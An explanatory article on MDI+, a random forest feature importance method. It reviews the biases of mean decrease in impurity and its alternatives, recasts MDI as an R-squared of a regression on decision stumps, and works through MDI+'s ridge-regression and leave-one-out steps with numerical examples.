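# MDI+: Bin Yu and colleagues' framework for random forest feature importance

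## What do random forest importance scores measure, and why are they distrusted?

MDI+ is a method for scoring how much each input feature contributes to the predictions of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues introduced it in *MDI+* (2023) and revised the paper in 2025 under the title *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*. Abhineet Agarwal, Ana Kenney, Yan Shuo Tan and Tiffany Tang contributed equally, and the last author is Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. MDI+ is named after mean decrease in impurity (MDI), the default importance score for random forests in the software library scikit-learn.

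Scientists use importance scores to decide what to study next. The MDI+ paper, for example, uses data from the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia, with measurements of 5,000 genes in 472 cancer cell lines. A biologist can fit a forest that predicts how each cell line responds to a drug, rank the genes by importance, and test the top few in the laboratory, so a wrong ranking leads to experiments on the wrong genes.

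Part of the difficulty is that statisticians have no agreed definition of importance. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, notes that even ordinary linear regression has no theoretical quantity that an importance score should estimate. Each popular score measures something slightly different and fails in its own way.

### Trees, forests and impurity

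A decision tree predicts a response, such as a drug's effect, by sorting samples into groups. The tree-growing algorithm starts with all the training samples in one group, the root node. It tests every way of splitting the group in two at a threshold of a single feature, such as expression of gene A above or below 3.2, and keeps the split that makes the responses within the two new groups most alike. It then splits each new group the same way until it meets a stopping rule, such as a minimum group size. The final groups are called leaves. The tree predicts a new sample's response by averaging the responses of the training samples in the leaf where the new sample lands.

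Impurity is a measure of how much the responses in a node differ. For a numerical response it is the variance. Suppose a split $s$ divides node $t$, which holds $N(t)$ samples, into a left child $t_L$ and a right child $t_R$. With $\bar{y}$ for the mean response in each node, the impurity decrease of the split is

$$\hat\Delta(s) = \frac{1}{N(t)}\left(\sum_{i \in t}(y_i-\bar{y}_t)^2 - \sum_{i \in t_L}(y_i-\bar{y}_{t_L})^2 - \sum_{i \in t_R}(y_i-\bar{y}_{t_R})^2\right)$$

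At every node the algorithm picks the split with the largest decrease.

A small change in the data can produce a very different tree. Leo Breiman's random forest, published in 2001, reduces this instability by averaging many trees and using randomness to make them differ. It grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, $n$ random draws with replacement from the $n$ observations, and considers only a random subset of the features at each node. All $n$ draws miss a given observation with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 36.8% when $n$ is large, so each tree's bootstrap sample contains roughly 63.2% of the observations. These are the tree's in-bag samples. The rest are its out-of-bag samples, which can serve as a test set because the tree was grown without them.

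The MDI of feature $k$ in one tree is the sum of the impurity decreases from all the splits on that feature, each weighted by the share of samples that reach the split:

$$\mathrm{MDI}_k = \sum_{s \in S^{(k)}} \frac{N(t(s))}{n}\,\hat\Delta(s)$$

Here $S^{(k)}$ is the set of splits on feature $k$, and $t(s)$ is the node that split $s$ divides. The forest's MDI is the average over its trees. For example, if a node has four samples with responses 2, 4, 10 and 12, their squared distances from the mean of 7 add up to 68. A split that separates 2 and 4 from 10 and 12 reduces that total to 4, so the impurity decrease is (68 − 4)/4 = 16. The split adds 16 to its feature's MDI if the node is the root of a tree with four samples, but 1.6 if the node is deep in a tree with 40 samples.

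When the response is categorical, software usually measures impurity by the Gini index, so many papers call the score Gini importance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that the Gini index equals the variance when each category is coded as a 0-or-1 variable, so one definition covers both categorical and numerical responses.

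### Three alternatives to MDI

Mean decrease in accuracy (MDA), which Breiman also proposed, measures how much worse the forest's predictions become when the analyst shuffles a feature's values among the out-of-bag samples. Shuffling causes problems when features are correlated. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model with both sex and pregnancy among its inputs. After shuffling, the score depends on predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The forest has no data on pregnant men, so it must extrapolate.

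Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem in a simulation with ten features and known linear effects. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five were correlated at 0.9. With 2,000 observations, MDA ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true coefficient was 1.2. Permutation scores from a linear regression on the same data kept the correct order, which suggests that the problem comes from combining shuffling with a flexible model. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) had already proposed a conditional form of shuffling as a remedy in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, by Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), still argues against free shuffling and offers new restricted schemes.

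TreeSHAP comes from Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They showed that older tree scores can fall when a feature's true impact rises, and they turned to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For one sample, let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when the features in the set $S$ keep that sample's values and the others vary. With $p$ features in all, feature $i$ receives

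$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

This is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added, averaged over all orders of adding the features. The contributions add up to the difference between the sample's prediction and the baseline $v(\emptyset)$, and averaging their absolute values over the samples gives a global ranking. TreeSHAP computes these values quickly for trees. But Borgonovo and colleagues observe that it also evaluates the forest at unrealistic combinations of features, and it can assign importance to noise. When Loecher fitted a forest to the Titanic passenger list with passenger ID among the features, TreeSHAP gave the ID a clearly non-zero importance for survival. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes to the training data can also shift the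 values for individual samples considerably, even when every split in the tree stays fixed.

Li and colleagues, a group that included Yu, proposed MDI-oob, which changes the data used to calculate MDI. As a sample moves down a tree, the mean response changes from parent node to child at each split. The sum of these changes over the splits on feature $k$, written $f_k(x_i)$, is the feature's contribution to that sample's prediction. Li and colleagues proved that MDI is the average of $f_k(x_i)\,y_i$ over the in-bag samples, which amounts to a covariance between contribution and response. MDI therefore uses the same samples to build $f_k$ and to evaluate it. MDI-oob addresses this weakness by averaging over the out-of-bag samples instead. In simulations and on a genomic dataset, it often separated relevant from irrelevant features 5% to 10% better than competing scores. The fix is partial because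 importance in each tree is now measured on only about 37% of the data, and the splits still come from the in-bag search.

### The record against MDI

The best-documented fault of MDI is that it gives high scores to features with many possible values. Such features offer more places to split, so at least one split is more likely to look good by chance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 samples with a yes-or-no response and five features: one continuous, the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, no feature was related to the response, so all five should have scored alike. Averaged over 1,000 runs, MDI was much higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories. In the second experiment, only the two-category feature mattered, with a 0.3 probability of a "yes" in one category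 and 0.7 in the other. MDI still failed to identify it.

MDA did better in the same experiments, though still not well. Its scores for useless features averaged near zero, as they should, but the scores of the many-category features varied so much that one of them could rank first in any single run. MDA ranked the informative feature first in 96% of runs when the effect was strongest and in 23% when it was weakest. Guessing among the five features would give 20%.

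Loecher later found the same pattern on a larger scale, repeating a simulation design from Li and colleagues with 50 features. The first feature had two distinct values, the second three, and so on up to 51. Five of the first ten were signal features, which entered the formula for the response. Each importance measure was scored by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen signal feature above a randomly chosen non-signal one. Guessing gives 0.5. MDA scored 0.65 and TreeSHAP 0.66, but MDI scored 0.10, far worse than guessing, because the non-signal features were mostly the ones with many values.

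Deeper trees worsen the bias. A split never increases impurity, so each further split can only add to a feature's MDI. Li and colleagues note that if every feature is noise and the algorithm keeps splitting until each leaf is pure, the MDI scores add up to the entire variance of the response. They also proved, under mild conditions, that the expected total MDI of the noise features is at most a constant times $d\log(np)/m$, where $d$ is the maximum depth, $m$ the minimum leaf size, $n$ the number of samples and $p$ the number of features. Shallow trees with large leaves would keep the bias small, but practitioners usually grow deep trees because Breiman recommended them.

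Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, report that this bias makes MDI score genetic variants higher when the rarer version of the variant is relatively common in the population. They say MDI remains in use because it is simple and fast to compute. Health researchers still publish MDI rankings. *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana* (2026) ranks predictors of contraceptive use among 387 women by mean decrease in Gini impurity. A knowledge score ranked second, although it was not significant in a logistic regression (p = 0.642). The study suggests that the forest may have detected a non-linear effect or an interaction. That is possible, but if the knowledge score takes more distinct values than factors such as marital status, the bias that Strobl and colleagues described would also raise its rank.

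MDI also gives low scores to features that are correlated with others and, as Agarwal and colleagues stress, does so regardless of how the features relate to the response. A likely reason is that correlated features can replace one another, so splits that would all have used one feature are divided among several. This is a problem in genomics, where a gene that causes a disease often has expression levels close to those of nearby genes. MDA errs in the opposite direction, so an analyst who compares the two scores on correlated data may find that they disagree sharply and be unable to tell which is more accurate.

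Finally, the rankings change from run to run. Wang, Yang and Luo (2016), in *An experimental study of the intrinsic stability of random forest variable importance*, ran MDI and MDA ten times on each of 19 datasets, changing only the random numbers. They used 20,000 trees, far more than most analysts do. On a yeast dataset with 8 features and 1,484 samples, the MDI rankings agreed perfectly. On the ten datasets with thousands of features and few samples, the average overlap between two runs' lists of top features ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, where 1 means identical lists. They also report rank correlations close to zero on these datasets, but these are hard to reconcile with lists that share most of their members, so the overlap is probably the better guide. Removing a tenth of the data generally changed the rankings more than new random numbers did.

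### Yu's conditions for trusting an interpretation

Yu has argued for years that an interpretation deserves trust only if the model behind it predicts well and the interpretation survives reasonable changes to the data and to the analyst's choices. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), with Yu as last author, distinguishes errors that arise when a model captures the data poorly (low predictive accuracy) from those that arise when an interpretation method captures the model poorly (low descriptive accuracy). The paper adds that an interpretation has to be relevant to its audience. It also treats stability as a prerequisite, so analysts should not interpret any part of a model that changes under appropriate perturbations.

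*Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) builds these ideas into a framework of three principles, known as PCS. Predictability is a reality check, usually a test of the model's predictions on data not used to fit it. Computability requires that the analysis be feasible with the available computing resources, and it includes simulations modelled on real data. Stability requires that a conclusion hold when the analyst perturbs the data, for instance by resampling, or makes a different but defensible choice of data cleaning, algorithm or model.

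The analyst first sets a threshold for prediction error and discards every model whose error exceeds it. The analyst then recomputes the result of interest, such as a ranking of genes, for each remaining model on each perturbed version of the data. Only what the results have in common is interpreted. MDI+ uses a version of this procedure to choose its settings.

Yu's notion of stability covers much more than the sampling error that statisticians usually report. In *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, Rewolinski and Yu (2025) illustrate the difference with 19 students who each cleaned the same dataset on children with head injuries, with the same instructions and the same advice from a doctor. When they applied the same decision rule for ordering brain scans to all 19 cleaned datasets, the share of serious injuries that the rule missed ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. The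 results varied more across students than across resamples of any one student's data, partly because of a few outliers.

The analyst has to decide which perturbations are reasonable, and a lenient choice will make almost anything look stable. Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice is subjective. They respond that analysts should write down and defend each choice so that others can dispute it, and that conventional statistics also depends on judgment whenever it assumes a probability model.

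A stable ranking can still be wrong. MDI's bias toward features with many values is systematic, so it would reappear across bootstrap samples, and a forest can predict well even when its MDI scores are misleading. Resampling alone would not reveal the error, but simulations in which the analyst knows the true signal features can. So can comparing different importance measures, which Rewolinski and Yu list among the reasonable perturbations. Yu and Kumbier describe the three principles as minimum requirements.

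## How is mean decrease in impurity an R-squared, and what does that reveal?

Every regression tree makes the same predictions as a linear regression whose inputs are variables built from the tree's splits. In that form, a feature's MDI is a multiple of an R-squared, the share of the response's variance that a model's predictions account for. This R-squared is computed on the same data used to grow the tree, which explains much of MDI's bias.

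### A tree as a linear regression

Agarwal and colleagues build one variable, a local decision stump, for each split in the tree. Suppose split $s$ divides node $t$ into children $t_L$ and $t_R$, which hold $N_L$ and $N_R$ training samples. The stump is

$$\psi_s(x) = \begin{cases} \sqrt{N_R/N_L} & \text{if } x \text{ is in } t_L \\ -\sqrt{N_L/N_R} & \text{if } x \text{ is in } t_R \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ never reaches } t \end{cases}$$

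When the two children are the same size, the three values are 1, −1 and 0.

Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard form of linear regression, picks the intercept and coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Klusowski (2021) proved in *Universal Consistency of Decision Trees in High Dimensions* that an OLS regression of the response on a tree's stumps reproduces the tree's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues credit the result to the 2024 version of that paper, by Klusowski and Tian, and write out a proof.

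The proof relies on the stumps being orthogonal, which means that the products of any two stumps' values, summed over the samples, total zero. If the two splits are in separate branches, no sample has a non-zero value on both stumps. Otherwise, one node lies inside a child of the other. The outer stump is then constant across the inner node, and the inner stump's values add up to zero there, because $N_L$ copies of $\sqrt{N_R/N_L}$ cancel $N_R$ copies of $-\sqrt{N_L/N_R}$.

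With orthogonal variables, OLS gives each variable the coefficient it would have if the others were absent. The squares of a stump's values add up to $N(t)$, the number of samples in the node, so its coefficient is

$$\hat\beta_s = \frac{1}{N(t)}\sum_i \psi_s(x_i)\,y_i = \frac{\sqrt{N_L N_R}}{N(t)}\,(\bar{y}_{t_L}-\bar{y}_{t_R})$$

For a sample that goes left, the product $\hat\beta_s\psi_s(x)$ simplifies to $\bar{y}_{t_L}-\bar{y}_t$, the change in the mean response from parent to child. For a sample that goes right, it is $\bar{y}_{t_R}-\bar{y}_t$. The regression's prediction is the intercept, which is the mean response at the root, plus the sum of these changes along the sample's path. All the means cancel except the leaf's, which is the tree's prediction.

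Statisticians more often write a tree as a regression with one indicator variable per leaf. That version is less useful for measuring importance because a leaf usually results from splits on several features, whereas a stump comes from one split and so belongs to one feature.

### MDI as an R-squared

The stumps can therefore be grouped by feature. Let $\hat{y}^{(k)}$ be the fitted values from an OLS regression on the stumps of feature $k$ alone. Theorem 3 of the 2025 paper states that

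$$\frac{\mathrm{MDI}_k}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2} = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}^{(k)}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2} = R^2(y,\hat{y}^{(k)})$$

To see why, write the impurity decrease of a split in terms of the gap between its children's means:

$$\hat\Delta(s) = \frac{N_L N_R}{N(t)^2}(\bar{y}_{t_L}-\bar{y}_{t_R})^2 = \hat\beta_s^2$$

The impurity decrease is the square of the stump's coefficient. Each stump contributes $\hat\beta_s^2 N(t)/n$ to the variance of the fitted values, and these contributions add up because the stumps are orthogonal. Their sum over the splits on feature $k$ is $\mathrm{MDI}_k$ by definition. In OLS, the R-squared is the variance of the fitted values divided by the variance of the response, so dividing $\mathrm{MDI}_k$ by the variance of the response gives the R-squared of the regression on feature $k$'s stumps.

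The values $\hat{y}^{(k)}$ are the partial model predictions for feature $k$. They don't require a separate regression, because they use the same coefficients as the full regression, with the other features' stumps held at their means, which are zero.

A tree with four observations illustrates the calculation. The responses are 1, 3, 6 and 10, with mean 5 and variance 11.5. The tree splits on $X_1$ at the root and then on $X_2$ in each branch.

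| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $y$ | Root stump ($X_1$) | Left stump ($X_2$) | Right stump ($X_2$) | Partial prediction for $X_1$ | Partial prediction for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 8 | 7 |

The root stump's coefficient is (1 + 3 − 6 − 10)/4 = −3. The other two are (1 − 3)/2 = −1 and (6 − 10)/2 = −2. For the first observation, the regression predicts 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, which is also the tree's prediction.

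Squaring the coefficients gives impurity decreases of 9, 1 and 4. All four observations reach the root, so the MDI of $X_1$ is 9. Half reach each lower node, so the MDI of $X_2$ is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. Dividing both MDI values by 11.5 gives R-squared values of 0.783 and 0.217.

The partial predictions give the same result. For $X_1$ they are 2, 2, 8 and 8, which differ from the responses by 1, 1, 2 and 2. The squared errors sum to 10, and the squared distances of the responses from their mean sum to 46, so the R-squared is 1 − 10/46 = 0.783.

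Earlier work had come close to this theorem. Li and colleagues' covariance formula for MDI uses a feature's contribution, which is its partial prediction minus the overall mean. In the example, the contributions of $X_1$ are −3, −3, 3 and 3, and the average of their products with the responses is again 9. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem follows from this formula, although Li's group did not connect it to regression. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, had shown that the sum of all the features' MDI scores, divided by the variance of the response, equals the R-squared of the whole tree. The four-observation tree has an R-squared of 1 because every leaf holds a single observation. Theorem 3 adds a separate R-squared for each feature.

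### Why more splits mean a higher score

A regression's R-squared on its own training data is too optimistic, and the problem grows with the number of coefficients. Each split adds a coefficient, so MDI should be most inflated for the features with the most splits. Agarwal and colleagues calculate the inflation in their Proposition 4. Suppose that $y_i = f(x_i) + \epsilon_i$, where the noise terms $\epsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Keep the features and the tree fixed and average over the noise. Then

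$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MDI}_k] = \mathrm{MDI}_k^{0} + \frac{\sigma^2\,|S^{(k)}|}{n}$$

where $\mathrm{MDI}_k^0$ is the score on noiseless data and $|S^{(k)}|$ is the number of splits on feature $k$.

By Theorem 3, $n \cdot \mathrm{MDI}_k$ is the squared length of the projection of the vector of $n$ responses onto the space spanned by feature $k$'s stumps. The projection has a signal part and a noise part, and the cross term between them has mean zero. The noise part has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2$ in each direction, and the stumps are orthogonal, so they span one direction per split on feature $k$. Its total expected squared length is therefore $\sigma^2|S^{(k)}|$, and dividing by $n$ gives the excess.

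In the four-observation tree with a noise variance of 1, the expected excess is 1/4 = 0.25 for $X_1$, which has one split, and 2/4 = 0.5 for $X_2$, which has two. The position of a split doesn't matter because noise shifts the means more in a small node, but MDI gives a small node less weight, and the two effects cancel exactly. In a deep tree, most of the excess therefore comes from the many small splits near the bottom.

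This can rank a useless feature above a useful one. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, a useful feature with a noiseless MDI of 0.20 and three splits has an expected score of 0.23, while a useless feature with a noiseless MDI of zero and 30 splits has an expected score of 0.30.

Features with few distinct values offer fewer places to split, so they tend to receive fewer splits. Once a branch has split on a binary feature, it can't split on that feature again. Li and colleagues also proved a bound on the total MDI of noise features, in which the factor $\log(np)$ falls to $\log p$ if every feature has a limited number of categories.

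Correlated features also tend to receive fewer splits each, because a split on one can take the place of a split on another. This happens less with independent noise features, since each offers a different way to fit the noise. Agarwal and colleagues use this argument to explain why MDI underrates correlated features.

But correlation does not always reduce a feature's chances. Scornet analysed a linear model with two positively correlated features, both with a coefficient of 1, and a third, independent feature. At the root, the tree chooses the independent feature only if its coefficient is larger than 2, because a split on either correlated feature also captures much of the other's effect. Negative correlation has the opposite result. The competition argument probably fits best when many of the correlated features have no effect of their own, as in the simulations by Agarwal and colleagues.

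Scornet's model also shows how arbitrary the division of MDI between correlated features can be. At a correlation of 0.75, the two features' scores add up to about 0.29 in a deep tree grown on unlimited data. If the tree splits on the first feature at the root, that feature can receive 0.27 and the other 0.02. Splitting on the second feature first can reverse the scores. Averaging over a forest evens out the scores, but only if the trees differ enough.

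### When the data also choose the tree

Proposition 4 requires a tree that is fixed in advance or independent of the responses used to compute MDI. An analyst could meet this condition by growing the tree on the in-bag samples and recomputing the node means and impurity decreases on the out-of-bag samples. The excess of $\sigma^2/n$ per split would still remain, because the new means would fit the noise in the new samples. MDI-oob avoids this particular problem by keeping the in-bag means.

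The proposition does not apply directly to standard MDI, because the algorithm chooses the splits by searching the same in-bag samples. Agarwal and colleagues expect the inflation to be worse in this case but do not calculate it.

Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just Add Noise*, provide part of the missing theory. They consider a response unrelated to any feature. For a split fixed in advance, $n$ times the expected impurity decrease is $\sigma^2$, however large the sample. They prove that when the algorithm searches for the best threshold of a continuous feature, $n$ times the decrease grows without limit as $n$ increases, whereas it stays bounded for a categorical feature. The probability that the root splits on a continuous feature therefore approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the trees have limited depth and every node that splits holds at least a fixed fraction of the samples, the categorical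 features' share of total MDI shrinks to zero.

Their main result concerns features that do matter. Let $Y = f(X) + g(Z) + \epsilon$, where $X$ is continuous, $Z$ is binary, and $X$, $Z$ and the noise are independent. Assume that splitting on $Z$ reduces the variance by more than any single split on $X$ could. In a large sample, the tree then splits on $Z$ at the root and has only $X$ left to use. If the tree keeps growing until its leaves are pure, the scores converge to

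$$\mathrm{MDI}_Z \to \mathrm{Var}(g(Z)), \qquad \mathrm{MDI}_X \to \mathrm{Var}(f(X)) + \sigma^2$$

MDI credits all the noise to the continuous feature. In one example, the continuous feature $X$, the other feature $Z$ and the noise each have variance 1, and $Y$ is their sum. The two features matter equally, but $X$ gets two thirds of the total MDI and $Z$ gets one third. This total matches Scornet's finding that, in large samples, the scores in a fully grown tree add up to the signal variance plus the noise variance. Scornet concluded that analysts should never compute MDI from fully grown trees.

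As a remedy, Li and Melikechi propose adding a tiny random number, between −0.0001 and 0.0001, to every value of each categorical feature before fitting the forest. The categories remain distinct, but each feature now has as many possible thresholds as a continuous one. In the example, each feature then receives half of the total MDI. The scores still contain noise, now split equally between the two features, so a useless feature can still receive a positive score.

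They tested this on simulated data with 200 samples, 25 continuous features and 25 binary ones. Five features of each type affected the response. With independent features and linear effects, MDI's average AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.94. When each continuous feature was correlated with a binary one, the average rose from 0.71 to 0.86. They also predicted the 18-month survival of 306 bladder cancer patients from 425 features. Cancer stage, an established predictor of survival, had a median rank of 36th over 50 random seeds with ordinary MDI and first with the added noise. Prediction error barely changed on 51 benchmark datasets.

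The method is easy to adopt because it needs no change to the forest software. The theory leaves out the resampling and the random choice of features that distinguish a forest from a single tree, although the experiments suggest that the same bias persists in forests. The comparisons did not include MDI+.

### Model mismatch

Agarwal and colleagues identify two faults, overfitting and what they call model mismatch. Model mismatch means that a regression on stumps suits some relationships poorly, however carefully the analyst evaluates it.

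A stump is a step function, so a tree can approximate a straight line only with a series of steps. A closer approximation needs more splits, and each split adds noise. Stumps are also local, so a tree estimates a feature's effect separately in each branch that splits on that feature. This wastes data when the effects of two features simply add up. In the four-observation tree, the left branch estimates the effect of $X_2$ as 3 − 1 = 2 and the right branch as 10 − 6 = 4, each from two observations. If the true effect is the same in both branches, a linear regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ does better because it uses all four observations for a single estimate of 3.

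Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, studied how well trees predict a response that is the sum of $s$ smooth functions, each of a different feature, plus noise. They proved that a tree's expected squared error cannot shrink faster than $n^{-2/(s+2)}$, even if someone who knows the true function chooses the splits. Methods designed for additive relationships can achieve an error of about $s/n^{2/3}$, provided the number of candidate features is not too large. With ten functions, these rates imply that halving the error takes about 64 times as much data for a tree and about 2.8 times as much for the specialized methods. Tan and colleagues attribute the gap to the way each leaf averages only its own observations. Their proof assumes that the splits and the leaf means come from separate samples, and it covers only single trees,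 so a forest may do somewhat better.

Scornet proved that when features are independent and their effects on the response are additive, MDI from trees of limited depth still converges to the right answer, which is the variance that each feature contributes. But this result is for very large samples, so it doesn't apply to a biologist ranking genes with data from only 472 cell lines.

OLS and R-squared are also a poor match for yes-or-no responses because both rely on squared errors. When the response is coded as 1 or 0, the tree's own predictions are proportions between 0 and 1. A partial prediction includes only one feature's share of the changes along a path, so it can fall below 0 or rise above 1, where it isn't a valid probability.

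Squared errors also give outliers great influence. Suppose someone mistypes the last response in the four-observation example as 100 instead of 10. The tree still splits on $X_1$ first, but the R-squared of $X_1$ drops from 0.78 to 0.37 and that of $X_2$ rises from 0.22 to 0.63, which reverses their ranking.

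## How does MDI+ compute importance, and how are its settings chosen?

MDI+ starts from a trained random forest and keeps its splits. In each tree, it replaces the OLS regression on stumps with one that suits smooth relationships better and overfits less. It then measures how well each feature's part of that regression predicts the response. The analyst chooses the type of regression and the measure of accuracy, and Agarwal and colleagues propose a way of using the data to guide these choices.

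### The four steps for one tree

In step 1, MDI+ builds the variables for the regression. For every feature that the tree splits on, it takes the feature's stumps and adds the raw feature, such as a gene's expression level. The regression can then fit a straight line with one coefficient where the tree would need many splits, which reduces the model mismatch. Analysts can also add other variables derived from the feature. MDI+ computes these variables for in-bag and out-of-bag samples, whereas MDI uses only in-bag samples.

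Step 2 fits a regularized GLM. The default for a numerical response is ridge regression, which chooses the intercept $\alpha$ and coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - \alpha - \tilde\Psi(x_i)^\top\beta\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

Here $\tilde\Psi(x_i)$ is the list of stump values and raw features for sample $i$, and a larger penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the coefficients more. The penalty limits overfitting. It also stabilizes the coefficients, which could otherwise be unstable because a raw feature is correlated with its own stumps and the variables can outnumber the samples. For a yes-or-no response, the analyst can use logistic regression, whose predictions always lie between 0 and 1. For data with outliers, Huber regression gives large errors less weight than squared error does.

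MDI+ chooses $\lambda$ by leave-one-out (LOO) prediction. Refitting the regression $n$ times would be slow, so MDI+ uses a shortcut from *A scalable estimate of the extra-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out* (Rad and Maleki, 2018). The shortcut starts from the coefficients fitted to all the data and estimates, in one step, how they would change without sample $i$. For ridge regression with a given $\lambda$, this estimate is exact, and the LOO error for sample $i$ is $e_i/(1-h_i)$, where $e_i$ is the sample's error from the full fit and $h_i$ measures how strongly the sample influences its own prediction.

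Step 3 makes a partial prediction for each feature $k$ and sample $i$:

$$\hat{y}_i^{(k)} = g^{-1}\Bigl(\hat\alpha_\lambda + \tilde\Psi^{(k)}(x_i)^\top\hat\beta^{(k)}_{-i,\lambda} + \sum_{j \neq k} \bigl(\bar\Psi^{(j)}\bigr)^\top\hat\beta^{(j)}_{-i,\lambda}\Bigr)$$

The variables derived from feature $k$ keep their values for sample $i$, and all the others take their means, written $\bar\Psi^{(j)}$. The function $g^{-1}$ converts the result to the scale of the response, for example to a probability in logistic regression. The subscript $-i$ marks coefficients fitted without sample $i$. Leaving out the sample addresses a problem with MDI, which tests a regression on the same responses used to fit its coefficients.

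Step 4 compares the partial predictions with the responses:

$$\mathrm{MDI}^+_k = m(\mathbf{y}, \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{(k)})$$

The metric $m$ can be any measure that is higher for closer matches. The default is R-squared for numerical responses and negative log-loss for yes-or-no responses. Log-loss penalizes confident wrong probabilities most heavily. A feature's MDI+ score for the forest is the average of its scores over the trees.

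The tree with responses 1, 3, 6 and 10 shows how much these changes can matter when all four observations are in-bag and the model is ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$.

| $y$ | MDI prediction from $X_1$ | MDI+ prediction from $X_1$ | MDI prediction from $X_2$ | MDI+ prediction from $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.29 | 4 | 5.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.82 | 6 | 6.34 |
| 6 | 8 | 7.55 | 3 | 3.62 |
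| 10 | 8 | 6.34 | 7 | 4.49 |
| **R-squared** | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.22 | −0.48 |

The score of $X_2$ becomes negative, which means its partial predictions are worse than predicting the mean. Each branch has only two observations for estimating the effect of $X_2$. In the left branch, the ridge estimate is 1.58 with all the data but −1.09 without the first observation.

The example also shows how the raw feature helps. The original tree estimates the effect of $X_2$ as 2 in the left branch and 4 in the right. Ridge regression on all four observations shrinks these estimates to 1.58 and 2.92. The average effect shrinks by a quarter but the difference between the branches shrinks by a third, because the raw feature gives the regression a second way to fit the effect the branches share. Without the raw feature, both would shrink by a third.

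MDI+ gives a score of minus infinity to any feature that no tree splits on. Scores can be negative, so a score of zero would rank an unused feature above $X_2$ in this example, and above every other feature under negative log-loss, which is never positive. If only some trees skip a feature, imodels (the Python package that contains MDI+) defaults to an intercept-only prediction for that feature in those trees.

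### Recovering the older scores

With other settings, the same four steps produce ordinary MDI divided by the variance of the response, or a measure closely related to MDI-oob.

| | MDI | MDI-oob | MDI+ (regression default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Stumps | Stumps | Stumps and raw features |
| Regression | OLS | OLS | Ridge |
| Samples used for scoring | In-bag | Out-of-bag | All, by LOO |
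| Metric | R-squared | R-squared | R-squared |

Agarwal and colleagues describe MDI-oob as equivalent to MDI+ with the settings in the middle column, but the match is not exact. The original MDI-oob, which the R package tree.interpreter can calculate, is the out-of-bag average of a feature's contribution times the response. The same average taken over in-bag samples equals R-squared times the variance of the response, but this equality generally fails out of bag. For example, doubling all of a feature's contributions doubles the average but can lower R-squared, because the predictions overshoot.

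### What leave-one-out does not refit

LOO removes a sample's influence on the coefficients but not on the splits. Tang notes in *A generalized random forest framework for improved prediction and interpretations* that the approximation works without refitting the forest. This makes it fast, but also means that every in-bag sample's response has already helped shape the tree.

Suppose a useless feature has 100 possible thresholds. The tree-growing algorithm picks the one that best separates high from low in-bag responses, partly by fitting their noise. Leaving out one sample changes the coefficients slightly but doesn't change the threshold, which that sample helped determine. The partial predictions can therefore look better than they would on new data. The same problem arises when an analyst selects variables on a full dataset before cross-validating the model.

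Out-of-bag samples avoid this problem, but Agarwal and colleagues found that LOO often outperformed out-of-bag evaluation. This may be because LOO scores each tree on all the samples instead of about 37% of them, an advantage that can outweigh its remaining bias.

### RF+ as a prediction model

The regressions from step 2 also form a prediction model, RF+, which averages their full predictions over the trees. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (Tang, Levina and Zhu, 2026) compares RF+ with model trees, an older method that fits a separate regression in each leaf. RF+ instead fits one regression across all the leaves of a tree, so samples throughout the tree help estimate a feature's linear effect, while the stumps capture local departures from it.

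Agarwal and colleagues compared RF+ with the original random forest on 32 random splits of each dataset, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. For regression, they predicted the responses of the 472 cancer cell lines to 24 drugs. RF+ with ridge regression had a higher average test R-squared for 23 of the drugs. On the 18 drugs where the random forest's R-squared exceeded 0.1, the average relative gain was 4.4%, such as a rise from 0.300 to 0.313. The 24 tasks share the same cell lines and genes, so they provide less evidence than 24 unrelated datasets would.

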